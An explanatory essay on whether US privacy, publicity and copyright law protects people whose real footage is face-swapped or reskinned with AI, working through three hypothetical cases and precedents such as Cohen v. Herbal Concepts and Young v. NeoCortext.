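# Legal protection for people whose real footage is partly altered by AI

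## What is a hybrid edit, and who is harmed by one?

A hybrid edit is real footage of a person in which AI replaces part of the picture, usually the face or the whole visible figure, and keeps the rest. The body, voice, gestures and room can all come from the original recording while a stranger, or an AI-generated rabbit, seems to perform in it. Hybrid edits are a type of deepfake, a realistic fake image, video or sound recording made with AI. The term comes from a Reddit user named "deepfakes", who in November 2017 uploaded hybrid edits that put film stars' faces on porn actors' bodies. Jessica Klein recounts this in MIT Technology Review's *看到自己的身体被用于深度伪造色情内容的震惊*, a May 2026 article about the people whose bodies are used this way.

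Most of the argument since then has been about the faces. That leaves out the source person, whom the camera filmed and whose body, movement or voice is still in the video. Source persons took part in the recording, often willingly and for pay, but did not agree to the later edit. Whether any law protects them depends a good deal on how much of them the edit leaves, which varies with the technique.

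### How the edits are made

Face-swap software edits a video frame by frame. In each frame, it finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, which together show the angle of the head and the expression. A neural network then draws the new face at the same angle and with that expression. Finally, the software lays the new face over the old one, matches the colour and lighting of the skin, and softens the join.

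Face-swap programs of the late 2010s had to train on many pictures of both people. One network, the encoder, learned to reduce any face to a short numerical description of its pose, expression and lighting. A separate network for each person, the decoder, learned to rebuild that person's face from such a description. To make the swap, the user ran a frame of the source person through the encoder and then through the other person's decoder. Many current tools skip this training and work from a single photograph of the new face.

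A face swap keeps the source person's performance as well as their body. The new face smiles when they smiled because the software copied their expressions. A swap usually covers only the area between the brow and the chin, so their hair, ears, neck and the outline of their head tend to stay.

Newer tools replace the whole figure. Typically the software reduces the person in the video to a record of motion, like a moving stick figure with extra detail for the hands and face. The user supplies a picture of a new character, and a video generator draws that character performing the recorded motion, either in the original scene or in a new one. *AI reskinning* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on the Greek site Techblog, describes one commercial example, Genjutsu, from Higgsfield AI. The user uploads any video and changes the character, the location or the product, while the rest of the shot stays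 the same. Tools like this cost very little to use, and they are not fringe products. NVIDIA recently invested in Higgsfield in a funding round that valued the company at $5.4 billion.

An edit like that can remove all of the source person's appearance. It keeps their movement and timing, along with whatever the user chose to leave of the background and sound. People who copy a creator's video this way, replacing the creator with an AI-generated character, call it reskinning.

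### Three roles, often three people

Besides whoever makes it, a hybrid edit can involve the source person, an inserted identity, and the owner of the footage. The inserted identity is the face or character that takes the source person's place, and it may or may not belong to a real person. The owner may be the source person or a studio.

In the adult industry, these roles can belong to different people. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer who has represented adult performers since 2006, told MIT Technology Review about his first client with this problem, about 20 years ago and well before AI was used for such edits. She had been searching for Nicole Kidman online and found porn of herself with Kidman's face added. Kidman was the inserted identity and the client was the source person, but neither necessarily owned the film. Silverstein adds that contracts written before AI might let a publisher do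 anything with the content, using any technology discovered later. Performers who signed such terms were thinking of the move from VHS to DVD. Many performers now film, edit and sell their own videos, which makes them both source person and owner.

When the inserted face belongs to an invented person, the editor may have no interest in who appears in the original footage. 404 Media found a YouTube tutorial, with 340,000 views, on building a fictional influencer from other people's Reels (short Instagram videos). The narrator tells viewers to look for strangers whose body shape and hair colour resemble the invented model's, then picks someone at random, downloads every Reel on their account, and swaps in the model's face.

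One person can also hold two roles at once. The British guitarist Sophie Lloyd is the source person in videos that other accounts have copied and reskinned to remove her identity. Scammers have also impersonated her, and she told *Guitar World* that she has had dozens of emails from people who believed they had spent months on video calls with her. The law may treat the removal of her identity very differently from its use in a scam.

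### Cases A, B and C

Three simplified cases cover most of the range. In each, the source person agreed to the original recording and not to the edit.

**Case A** is a sexual video in which another real person's face replaces the source person's. In one version the source person has a visible tattoo, and in the other their body has no mark that a viewer would recognize.

The closest incident is that of "Jennifer", a pseudonym. In 2023, having just taken a research job at a nonprofit, she ran her new professional headshot through a facial recognition program to see whether it would find the porn videos she had made in her early twenties. It found them, as well as a copy of one with somebody else's face on her body. She told MIT Technology Review that she first took the woman for a different person, then recognised the garish background from a video she had shot around 2013. The program had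 matched her because her own chin, brow and cheekbones still showed in the altered image. She compares the effect to a mask made of another person's face. The article does not name that person.

**Case B** is an ordinary talking video with an invented face. The source person's voice, body, clothes and background all remain.

This is roughly what happened to Paige Davis, a content creator featured in Tom's Guide's *Digital body snatchers*. A friend and a follower each sent her a video of a woman talking in a car. The voice, the pitch, the hand gestures, the outfit and even the seatbelt were hers. "Literally all she did was change the face," Davis says of whoever posted it. Thousands of her followers reported the clip, but it came down for good only after she filed a formal intellectual property claim. In Guitar World's *It was identical. Same room, same guitar, same movements*, Mari Zaghete,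 a 19-year-old Brazilian guitarist, describes a similar edit to a video of her playing. The audio, the setting and her facial expressions were unchanged, but the face was different.

**Case C** is a performance that someone has redone with an invented character. Only the movement, the timing and the setting remain.

The best-known examples come from an investigation that BBC Verify published on 22 November 2026. *多位欧美创作者原创视频遭AI篡改，被用于产品推广和诈骗* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (*Beijing News*), summarised it five days later. One example is Kjetil Krogstad, a Norwegian who dances in a suit while holding a cup of tea. In March his followers told him that an AI-generated rabbit was doing one of his dances. The rabbit's version got millions of views, more than the original, and the account behind it also promoted a course on making money from AI content.

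The copies of Sophie Lloyd's footage came from several accounts. One Facebook account had posted hundreds of short videos of a guitarist called "Mila Vasari", and the BBC found that at least three reproduced Lloyd's playing, with the same music, movements and facial expressions. There is no sign that Vasari exists. In places her fingers are misshapen, or a string stays still when she plucks it, as one would expect from software that redraws the hands. Unlike Case C, these copies include the sound of Lloyd's playing, which might matter to a court. Case C excludes sound so that we can see what protection movement has by itself.

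| | What AI replaces | What remains of the source person | Inserted identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, with tattoo | Face | Body, visible tattoo, movement | A real person |
| Case A, without tattoo | Face | Body with no distinctive mark, movement | A real person |
| Case B | Face | Voice, body, clothes, background | Invented |
| Case C | The whole figure | Movement, timing, setting | Invented |

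### The reverse edit

Much of the law on deepfakes addresses a different kind of edit, one that keeps a person's identity and changes what the body is or does. "Nudify" apps are the clearest example. A user uploads a photo of somebody in clothes, and the app returns that person's face on a fake naked body. The victim is the person whose face is shown, and the picture is meant to keep them recognisable. The body has no source person. The apps have almost certainly learned what bodies look like from online porn, according to MIT Technology Review, but no performer can show that a particular picture draws on their work. Silverstein says that generated bodies are now taking over and that he sees fewer deepfakes with an identifiable real body. If he is right, Case A may be getting rarer even as Cases B and C spread.

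Reverse edits need not be sexual. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) traced at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts whose videos keep the faces of real influencers but add AI voices and redrawn lips, so the influencers appear to read divisive scripts about the US-Canada trade war. The network posted 3,201 videos from 7 August 2026 and drew 22.1 million views.

At the other end of the scale, so little of the original can survive that "edit" is no longer the right word. Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes a synthetic speaker that repeated a real creator's words exactly. Because only the words were reused, there is no real footage to protect, and a claim would have to rest on the script.

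### What source persons say they lose

Jennifer's account of her own distress is the fullest on record. She calls the experience traumatic and likens it to "a new form of sexual violence". Somebody had used her body without her consent and had also involved her in what they did to the person whose face was added. She says it is a terrible feeling to know that "you are part of somebody else's abuse". Only source persons suffer this second harm. Jennifer had consented to sex on camera and to its publication, but not to being used to humiliate someone else, and money from the original video does not make up for that.

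Anne Craanen of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British organisation that studies extremism and online threats, calls this kind of damage "embodied harms". ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) describes it as real physiological and psychological damage from content that exists only virtually, and gives body dysmorphia and self-censorship as examples. An essay in the magazine *Real Life* argues that the harm is easy to miss because people tend to think of an intimate image as an inert record of a body, when the person in it may feel it as an extension of the self. If the image is only a record, a performer who has already published it loses nothing more once the face is removed, but if it is an extension of the self, a stranger has used the performer's body in a way they never chose.

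Other complaints are about money. The adult creator Allie Eve Knox points out that performers pay for equipment and locations and spend hours editing, and then somebody else makes money from the result. Lloyd says that she and other musicians depend on people's interactions with their videos for visibility, income and opportunities. Tina Kendall, who studies online culture at Anglia Ruskin University, says in Βλαχάκης that the copyists earn money from subscription pages with adult content, promotion of meme coins, and platforms' payments to popular accounts. "Mila Vasari" pointed viewers to a page on Fanvue, a subscription site.

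It is harder to say how much of that the source person loses. The rabbit's millions of views may have come from people who would otherwise have watched Krogstad, or from people who wanted to see a rabbit. None of the reports measures how many views Krogstad lost. The claim of loss looks strongest where the original clip advertises something else. The American comedian Julia Jasunas, whose jokes were also given to AI characters, told the BBC that comedians post live clips to sell tickets. A viewer who credits the joke to the AI character has no reason to buy a ticket to the comedian's show.

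That harm overlaps with the loss of credit, which angers the musicians at least as much. Sophie Burrell, a guitarist who found her own room, guitar and movements on TikTok with an AI-generated player in her place, objects to people taking credit for a skill they never learned. She also dislikes that the accounts steer viewers towards whatever they are selling, which she told Guitar World "is usually something inappropriate". This is a milder form of Jennifer's complaint, outside pornography. Becky Baldwin, the bassist of Mercyful Fate, finds herself "lumped in with fake players" after nearly 15 years of touring and recording, a loss that even performers whom nobody has copied could suffer.

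All of this evidence is thin, because it comes from interviews with people who discovered an edit, recognised themselves and were willing to talk, and from the impressions of lawyers and firms that work for them. Lawyers for people whose *faces* appear in fake pornography can describe depression, sleeplessness and suicidal thoughts across many clients, but MIT Technology Review reports that there has been less study and discussion of the people whose bodies appear. Nobody knows how often this happens to them. The copyright enforcement company Takedown Piracy has had 130 million videos removed from Google alone, but it has not tracked how many showed a performer's body under someone else's face. Jennifer reasons that if it happened to "a very minor performer" it could happen to anyone who has shot porn, which may well be true.

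### Is the source person still identifiable?

Replacing a face can also help the person on camera, if nobody can then tell who they are. In one documentary, the BBC swapped interviewees' faces instead of blurring or pixelating them as it normally would, and told viewers that the faces were synthetic. Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees* presents this as a way to spare interviewees the bias that audiences bring to a blurred face.

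The same success could be disastrous for Jennifer or Davis, because most of the laws that might help them protect a person only if that person is identifiable, meaning that someone can recognise them from the material or what accompanies it. The incidents show that people can be recognised in several ways even when their face is gone. Software matched Jennifer's features, and she recognised the background herself. Recognition took Burrell less than a second. Porn performers often hear about a deepfake from devoted followers who know their tattoos, scars and birthmarks, which is why Case A needs its two versions. But an editor can erase a birthmark, and then there may be very little left to identify the person by. Silverstein regularly hears from performers who are sure that a body on screen is theirs but, when asked how they can tell, say that it just looks like it.

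## Can a person be identified in law when the face is gone?

Long before AI could remove a face, US courts had to decide whether people were identifiable without one, mostly in disputes over advertisements. They require something in the picture or recording that points to the plaintiff, but it need not be a face. They have accepted a bare back, the paint on a racing car, a pitcher's stance, a singer's voice and the set of a game show. Most of these rulings came at summary judgment, where a judge ends a case if no reasonable jury could decide it the other way, so a plaintiff who won had usually won only the right to a trial.

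### What can stand in for a face

In July 1977, Susan Cohen and her four-year-old daughter were bathing in a stream on a friend's land in Woodstock, New York, when a man photographed them nude from behind. He sold the picture to Herbal Concepts, which used it in magazine advertisements for a cellulite treatment. Neither face is visible, but Cohen's husband recognised them immediately when he came across the picture in one of the magazines.

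New York's privacy statute forbids using a person's "name, portrait or picture" for advertising or trade without written consent. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc.* (1984), Judge Simons, writing for the state's highest court, held that a jury could find a mother and daughter identifiable even though their faces weren't visible. He reasoned that a "portrait" presumably shows a face, so "picture" had to cover images that do not. He pointed to their hair, bone structure, body contours, stature and posture, and mentioned no scar or tattoo.

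It also limits such claims to plaintiffs who are recognisable from the advertisement alone, so a photograph of a hand or a foot "without identifying features" would not be enough. Simons contrasts the Cohens with the plaintiff in *Brauer v. Globe Newspaper Co.*, a Massachusetts case about a photograph that showed one ear and part of the outline of the back of a boy's head. The boy's side lost because witnesses could identify him only if they already knew about the photograph. Of these cases, *Brauer* is the closest to one where a claim failed because the body shown was unremarkable, though an ear and some hair are much less to go on than a whole naked back.

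Small details can decide whether a person is identifiable in law. In 1952 the magazine *True Confessions* illustrated a piece of fiction with a photograph of a crash involving the racing driver Donald Branson. He and some of his friends recognised the picture, and he complained that people teased him about it. In *Branson v. Fawcett Publications* (1954), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Illinois accepted that Branson was in the car but ruled against him, because the picture showed the underside of a racing car with no driver, number or distinctive mark in view. Only someone with "independent knowledge", such as a spectator, could connect it to him. The court doubted that even Branson would have recognised the picture if he had not seen the newspapers after the crash.

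A television commercial for Winston cigarettes used a photograph of racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher's car in which his face was not visible. The advertisers had changed the car's number from 11 to 71 and added a spoiler with the brand name on it. They kept the red paint, a thin white pinstripe that no other car had, and the oval behind the number, where other cars had a circle. Several viewers recognised the car at once, but the trial judge called the driver anonymous. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (1974), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed that nobody could recognise the man himself but held that the markings could still identify him despite the new number.

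This may be the most useful of the older cases for hybrid edits. The court considered what remained of a real picture of the plaintiff after someone had altered it. A tattoo that remains visible after a face swap is much like the pinstripe.

The Ninth Circuit later extended the idea to a pose. A 1994 advertisement for Killian's Red beer showed an old-time baseball game with a pitcher in his windup. Coors, the brewer, admitted that the artist had worked from a newspaper photograph of Don Newcombe in the 1949 World Series. Libation Law Blog's *Don Newcombe and the Beer Ad That Didn't Need His Name* (2019) reports that the drawing kept his stance, his proportions and the creases in his uniform, but changed the colouring of the cap and turned his number, 36, into 39. The face was not identifiable and the uniform belonged to no real team. Newcombe, a recovering alcoholic, recognised himself in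 the advertisement, as did his family, friends and former teammates.

*Intellectual Property Law* (Chakalian, 1999), a note on the case, reports that, on the evidence before the court, no other pitcher used Newcombe's stance. The court held that a stance so distinctive could count as a "likeness", and it gave some weight to the pitcher's skin tone and the nearly matching number. Chakalian objects that a stance cannot look like a person and can at most bring one to mind, which is a looser test. No jury applied either test, because the two sides agreed to end the case a month after the ruling. FanGraphs' *Don Newcombe and His Likeness* suggests that Coors probably paid.

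In the remaining two cases the plaintiff did not appear at all. After Bette Midler's manager turned down a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Judge Noonan sent the case to trial, writing that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face." But the holding covers only the widely known voice of a professional singer, deliberately imitated to sell something.

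Samsung's advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on what looked like the set of *Wheel of Fortune*, the show that Vanna White hosted. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin agreed that a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness" under California's statute. But he held that the state's judge-made right of publicity protects identity more broadly, and that the details of the advertisement together pointed to White. Many women wear gowns, and some turn letters on game boards, but only White did both on that set. One judge dissented, having found no California case that protected an identity without a name or likeness. Juries seem to have been more receptive to such claims. *J385*, a page of University of Oregon course notes, lists awards of $400,000 for Midler and $403,000 for White.

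These last two rulings help impersonated celebrities, but they also show why source persons have a problem. Nobody had filmed White or recorded Midler for the advertisements, and it made no difference. Goodwin remarks that the analysis would have been the same if an actor or a dummy had been driving Motschenbacher's car. The right protects a connection in the audience's mind. A source person can show, perhaps beyond any doubt, that she was in front of the camera, but a court may still ask whether anyone can recognize her.

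### Who has to recognise the person, and from what?

A person can be identifiable in law without being recognizable to strangers. In *Cohen*, one husband's identification was enough, and the test was whether "someone familiar with the persons" could identify them. Newcombe was recognized by people who knew him, and Motschenbacher by viewers who knew his cars. A porn performer's devoted followers would seem to qualify easily as witnesses of this kind.

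It is less clear whether the plaintiff's own recognition is enough. When *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts, Inc.* was before New York's intermediate appeals court, two judges thought other people had to be able to recognise the likeness, while two others thought the plaintiff's own recognition would do. Silverman argued in a concurring opinion that New York's privacy statute protects a person's own feelings, so that person must recognise the picture, whereas defamation law protects reputation, which depends on what others understand. On further appeal, Simons said in a footnote that the plaintiff's own recognition "might be sufficient", but left the question open because neither Cohen had given evidence that she recognised herself.

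Jennifer recognized the garish background in the deepfake because she had worked in front of it. That could be enough to identify her on Silverman's view, but the other view requires a friend, a colleague or a fan who can pick her out.

A witness can have outside knowledge as long as the picture itself supports the recognition. Ira Cohen had been at the stream when the photographer appeared and had chased him off. Herbal Concepts argued that this tainted his evidence, but the court held that a judge or jury could still conclude that he had recognised his wife and daughter from the photograph. Outside knowledge cannot make up for a picture with nothing in it to identify the person, however, which was the problem with Branson's claim.

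Context inside the material counts. Simons cites an earlier case in which the phrase "The Greatest" under a drawing helped to identify Muhammad Ali, and suggests that two people may be easier to recognise together than apart. By the same reasoning, a performer's name in the title of a porn upload ought to help her even if the video shows somebody else's face. A follower's side-by-side comparison, posted on another site, looks more like the newspaper photographs in *Branson*. Comments beneath the video fall between the two, and it is unclear from these cases whether they would count.

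### Proof of origin is not recognition

If a performer has the original file, her lawyer can compare it with the deepfake and show that the footage matches throughout, down to the moment a hand passes a lamp. Companies can automate a similar comparison. Takedown Piracy, a copyright enforcement firm, makes a digital fingerprint of a video from tens of thousands of small visual data points. It told MIT Technology Review that it has fingerprinted more than half a billion videos, and that the fingerprint remains even if a pirate replaces the performer's face. A match is good evidence of where the footage came from, but not that a viewer would know whose body it is, because the software only compares files.

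In the decided cases, plaintiffs have had to be recognisable in the image, even when it was accepted that the image came from a photograph of them. Herbal Concepts conceded, for the purposes of the appeal, that the Cohens were the people in the photograph, but the court still asked whether they were recognisable. The court in *Branson* accepted the plaintiff's word that he was in the photographed car, but did not treat that as enough. Coors admitted that its artist had used a photograph of Newcombe but denied that the result was a likeness of him, and could have won on that denial if his stance had been an ordinary one.

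Proof of origin still helps a plaintiff whose witness recognised her body. The witness could be mistaken if the body looks ordinary, and a matching file removes that doubt. A jury that knows the body is the plaintiff's will also more readily believe that the witness recognised it. But *Cohen* and *Branson* suggest that the file cannot replace a witness who recognised her.

A match made by facial recognition software is harder to classify. The program that found Jennifer matched her headshot to the parts of her face that the swap had left. That is closer to what Ira Cohen did than to a fingerprint match, because the program started from her appearance and picked her out of the altered image. The older cases all involve human witnesses, so they do not settle whether a machine's match counts as identification. A defendant could argue that no person would have recognized her, and Jennifer could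 reply that any employer can run the same search.

### The privacy torts applied to Case A

Publicity claims like Newcombe's depend on a commercial use. The face-swapped sexual video in Case A may not have one if somebody posted it for amusement, so other claims could matter more. US lawyers usually divide invasion of privacy into four wrongs, which Koelsch lists as intrusion on someone's seclusion, public disclosure of private facts, placing someone in a false light, and appropriation of a name or likeness. The claims most likely to fit are disclosure, false light, and a separate tort, intentional infliction of emotional distress.

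Which claims Jennifer can bring depends on the state. She works in New York City, and New York recognises neither disclosure nor false light. Courts there allow a privacy claim only under a statute, according to *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Publicity Law*, and the statute applied in *Cohen* covers only advertising and trade. New York has since passed separate laws that let people sue over intimate images shared without consent and over digitally altered sexual images, and neither has that limit.

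Elsewhere, a false light claim requires publicity that gives a false and highly offensive impression of the plaintiff. The person whose face was added has an obvious claim, because the video shows them having sex that they never had. The source person, however, did have the sex shown, and the video is false only in suggesting that her body is someone else's. A viewer who believes that forms no impression of her. Her claim is stronger if a tattoo identifies her, because a follower who recognises it might think that she helped make the fake and so took part in humiliating the other woman. Jennifer's complaint of being "part of somebody else's abuse" is similar, but a false light claim would depend on what other people think of her.

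A claim for public disclosure of private facts fits even less well if the source person had already released the video, because the deepfake reveals less about her than the original does. The claim would be serious if she had recorded the video for a partner and kept it private, but she would still have to show that the published version discloses something about *her*, which again depends on who can recognise her.

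A claim for emotional distress looks more promising, at least from past cases about sexual images. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that intentional infliction of emotional distress was one of the successful claims in his 2018 study of how courts had resolved cases of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). He and Angie Jin compiled 87 civil and criminal cases going back to the 1980s, and he noticed that plaintiffs seemed to win regularly, contrary to the common view that the legal system fails them (Goldman, 2017, *New Draft Article*).

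That should not encourage source persons much. Goldman and Jin thought they had probably found only a small fraction of all cases, and people with hopeless claims tend not to sue. More importantly, Goldman announced the 87 cases in April 2017, seven months before the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. The study records how courts treated older kinds of NCII, so we can't infer from it how they would treat a plaintiff whose face somebody has replaced.

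Goldman himself sees two obstacles. The plaintiff must be clearly identifiable in the content, and some of the relevant laws may require an intent to harm that individual. Someone who puts a film star's face on a porn scene may want to degrade the star or just get views, and never think about the performer whose body is shown. The tort itself usually also covers reckless conduct, but it is hard to be reckless about the feelings of a person you had not considered. Newcombe's emotional distress claim failed even though he was famous and his friends had recognised him at once.

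Goldman says that if no unique markers show whose body it is, US law "doesn't really treat [this content] as invasion of privacy", because "we don't know who to attribute it to". Corey Silverstein, the adult industry lawyer, says an editor can easily remove such markers. Erasing a birthmark or changing the size of a body part may be enough to leave a performer unable to prove that the body is hers, even though she recognizes it.

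Both are probably right about how such claims tend to go, but *Cohen* suggests that they overstate the point. Susan Cohen had no reported birthmark, yet her husband recognised her from her back and posture. MIT Technology Review also says that small edits make it impossible to identify someone "beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard for a criminal conviction. In an ordinary civil claim, the plaintiff only has to show that the body is more likely than not hers. With a matching file she may be able to do that even after the birthmark has been removed, though she could still lose on whether she is recognisable.

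Case A is also more complicated than *Cohen*, because the Cohens' faces were missing, while the source person in Case A appears with somebody else's face. A viewer might wonder who a faceless person is, but has no reason to wonder about someone who appears to have a face. The nearest comparison is Motschenbacher's false number, which the court left for a jury to weigh against the pinstripe. But a face is much stronger evidence of identity than a number, and jurors might well think that no ordinary viewer would identify the source person despite it.

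### Is being mistaken for someone else the injury?

A source person could object that viewers see someone else only because the editor replaced her face. If she has a claim after a clumsy swap but not after a perfect one, editors benefit from removing her more thoroughly. Goodwin made a similar point in *White* when he warned that a fixed list of forbidden methods would only challenge advertisers to think of another.

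There is some judicial support for letting people sue even when they can't be identified. In the intermediate *Cohen* appeal, Justice Asch thought that neither mother nor daughter was identifiable, so their privacy claims had no merit. He would still have let them sue for unjust enrichment, on the theory that Herbal Concepts had benefited from their bodies without paying, whether or not anybody knew whose they were. No other judge in the case adopted this theory. The highest court considered it obvious that nobody can appropriate an identity that the picture does not reveal.

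The objection is stronger against one reason for the rule than against the other. The first reason is that courts need a way to turn away people who wrongly believe that an anonymous body is theirs. Recognition used to be a sensible filter, but file matching is now a better one, so the need for a filter is a poor reason to dismiss someone who has the original footage. The second reason is that these claims exist to stop people from exploiting or exposing an *identity*, and that harm has not happened if no one connects the video with the plaintiff. She has suffered a different harm, because somebody has used her body or her work without permission, and in Case C another character gets the credit for it. A law against that would need to depend on whose performance it was and whether that person agreed to the edit.

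Unless such a law set a threshold for how much of a person must remain, anyone whose elbow appeared in an advertisement could sue. The BBC could still use face swaps to protect interviewees, because they had agreed to it. The objection is a good argument for changing the law where the footage is clearly the plaintiff's, but it would probably fail under the existing privacy torts, except perhaps before a judge who agrees with Silverman that a plaintiff's recognition of herself is enough.

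### The evidence in Cases A, B and C

**Case A** depends heavily on the tattoo. If it is visible and distinctive, followers can testify that they recognized the performer by it, and *Motschenbacher* supports treating it as a sign of identity even though the face is someone else's. Without it, she would have to be identified by her build and posture, any edges of her own face that the swap missed, and the room. Under *Cohen*, a body can be enough for someone who knows it well, but she would need a partner or close friend willing to give evidence about a porn video.

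**Case B**, the talking video with an invented face, is the strongest of the three. The voice is the source person's own, so she needs only *Midler*'s observation that people know one another by voice, not its rule about imitating famous singers. Her clothes, gestures and background also help identify her, much as the gown and the set did for White. Paige Davis also has the right witnesses, the friend and the many followers who recognised her. An invented face is easier to discount than a real one because there is no other real person viewers could think the video shows.

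In **Case C**, there is plenty of evidence that the rabbit video was made from Kjetil Krogstad's, but much less that people can identify him in it. If the rabbit's every step falls on the same beat as his, in the same setting, a side-by-side comparison would leave little doubt about what the rabbit's maker copied. His followers noticed without one. But they may have recognised the *dance* because they had seen his video of it, as Branson's friends had seen the newspapers. Newcombe's stance was different because he used it whenever he pitched, and apparently nobody else did. So a fair test for Krogstad would be whether someone who knew his dancing, but had never seen that clip, would say that the rabbit moves like him.

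Some performers could be identified without their faces. A familiar costume and props, such as a suit and a cup of tea, would help if the edit kept them, but a recognisable act does not guarantee a successful claim. Robert Donchez, who sold beer at Colorado sports grounds as "Bob the Beerman", sued Coors for using what he said was his character in a national campaign. *"Beerman" Served a Cold Response from Tenth Circuit* recounts that the trial court dismissed his claim and the appeals court agreed. A creator with ordinary gestures would have an even weaker case, however exactly the software copied them.

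## Do publicity rights and digital replica laws cover a performance given a new face?

Besides being recognisable, a source person bringing a publicity claim usually has to show that somebody used her identity to sell or promote something, and that federal copyright law does not override her claim. The closest US case concerns an app that put users' faces on a television contestant's body. The contestant's claim survived challenges on both points at an early stage, but the facts were unusually favourable.

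### What the plaintiff has to prove

California has two overlapping rights of publicity. One is in section 3344 of its Civil Code, which covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. To win under it, a plaintiff must establish five things:

1. The defendant knowingly used her identity.
2. The defendant took her name or likeness for some advantage, commercial or not.
3. The use had a direct connection to a commercial purpose.
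4. She did not consent.
5. The use injured her.

Judges created the other, broader right, which let Vanna White sue over a robot. It does not require knowledge or a direct commercial connection.

Section 3344's test of recognition for photographs and film is whether someone looking "with the naked eye" can tell that the person shown is the person complaining. A match by facial recognition software, like the one that found Jennifer, would probably not be enough by itself.

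In Case B, the talking video with an invented face, Paige Davis could rely on her voice. The statute did not help Bette Midler because the voice in the Ford commercial belonged to her former backing singer, but the voice in the copied video is Davis's own. Whoever changed the face must have known that the video showed a real person, and Davis never agreed to the edit. Commercial purpose would be harder to show. Davis has a good argument if the account sent viewers to a subscription page, as "Mila Vasari" did. If it only collected views, the connection to a commercial purpose is doubtful, because courts do not normally treat a video as an advertisement for itself.

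New York is stricter, because Davis could rely only on the statute from *Cohen* and would have to show that somebody used her picture or voice for advertising or trade. Her gestures and her car might help people recognise her, but New York has no general right in "identity" that would protect these on their own.

In Case C, the redone performance, Kjetil Krogstad could point to something for sale, because the account behind the dancing rabbit also promoted a course. But the video contains neither his voice nor his picture, so he would need California's broader right. He would also have to persuade a court that the dance identifies him the way the *Wheel of Fortune* set identified White.

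### The man from *Big Brother*

NeoCortext's phone app Reface lets users search a catalogue of clips for a well-known person, upload a photo of themselves, and put their own face on that person's body. The catalogue included footage of Kyland Young from the CBS reality show *Big Brother*. Young had not agreed to this or been paid for it. He was the source person, and each user supplied the inserted identity.

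The free version stamped "made with reface app" on every result. Users could remove the stamp by subscribing, for $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life. Young sued under section 3344 on behalf of himself and other Californians whose likenesses the app had used. He argued that the stamped clips were "teasers" for the subscription and that the unstamped ones were a paid product that featured him.

NeoCortext asked the court to dismiss the suit, partly under California's "anti-SLAPP" law, which lets defendants end weak claims against their speech early. In *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2023), federal trial judge Wesley Hsu refused. He accepted that the app helps its users express themselves, but he still had to consider whether Young had a valid claim. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

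The argument that matters most to source persons was about "transformative use". California law protects a work that turns a celebrity's likeness into something sufficiently new. Courts ask whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. NeoCortext said transformation was the whole purpose of Reface, because Young's face does not appear in the result.

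Hsu replied that only the face changed. In at least some clips, the rest of Young's body remained in the setting where he had become famous. Hsu compared the clips to a Hallmark card that put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress's body. The Ninth Circuit had refused to treat the card as transformative as a matter of law, since it still showed Hilton waiting tables as she had on television. Reface did the reverse, keeping the body and replacing the face, but the scene was just as familiar. Hsu added that the app depends on this familiarity, because the fun is the "shock value" of seeing your own face on a body you recognise.

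The Ninth Circuit rejected NeoCortext's appeal in *Kyland Young v. Neocortext, Inc* (2024). It held that a jury could find the clips insufficiently transformative, because Young alleged that they showed him in the roles he is known for. It also agreed that he had plausibly alleged knowing use, since his clips were in a database that users could search for particular people. The court refused to consider a separate First Amendment defence because NeoCortext had not properly raised it in the trial court.

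The decision is unpublished, does not bind later courts, and left the merits undecided. Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported that the suit would go back to the trial court, where NeoCortext could still argue to a jury that the clips were transformative.

### Does the reasoning reach an ordinary face swap?

Publicity law partly covers a performance given a new face. The stamped clips at the centre of the appeal were finished clips that no longer showed Young's face, but the judges still accepted that they could misuse his likeness. A defendant therefore can't defeat a publicity claim just because the plaintiff's face is missing.

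But NeoCortext did not argue that Young was unrecognisable. Its main objection to the elements of his claim was that it had not *knowingly* used his identity. Anyone who found Young in the catalogue and made a clip knew whose body it was, so neither court had to decide whether a stranger would recognise him. An uploader who puts a performer's name in the title of a face-swapped video gives her similar evidence that viewers knew whose body they were seeing. Most source persons are not named this way, and the people who reskin their videos want viewers to believe in the new character. The "shock value" argument is hard for Davis to use because her editor had no interest in reminding anyone of her.

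The stamp also mattered because it turned each clip into an advertisement. That supplied the commercial purpose and, as the next cases show, kept copyright law from overriding the claim. The same argument may be harder to make against a reskinning tool that stamps its name on free videos if users upload whatever footage they like, as they do with Higgsfield's Genjutsu, because the company can say that it does not know who is in it. Young's argument depended on a catalogue that NeoCortext had compiled. Without one, the more likely defendant is the person who made the edit, who may be anonymous and have little money.

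### When copyright law overrides the claim

The US Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are copyright claims under another name. The Ninth Circuit first asks whether the claim concerns the subject matter of copyright, such as a photograph, film or sound recording. If it does, the court asks whether the plaintiff is asserting a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

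In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued Sony over a sample of her recording in a Jennifer Lopez song. Sony had a licence from the recording's owner. The voice was Laws's own, but the court held that she was trying to stop the reproduction of a copyrighted recording, and only the recording's owner could do that. In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), former college athletes sued a company for selling photographs of them. They also lost, because they could not show any use of their likenesses outside the photographs.

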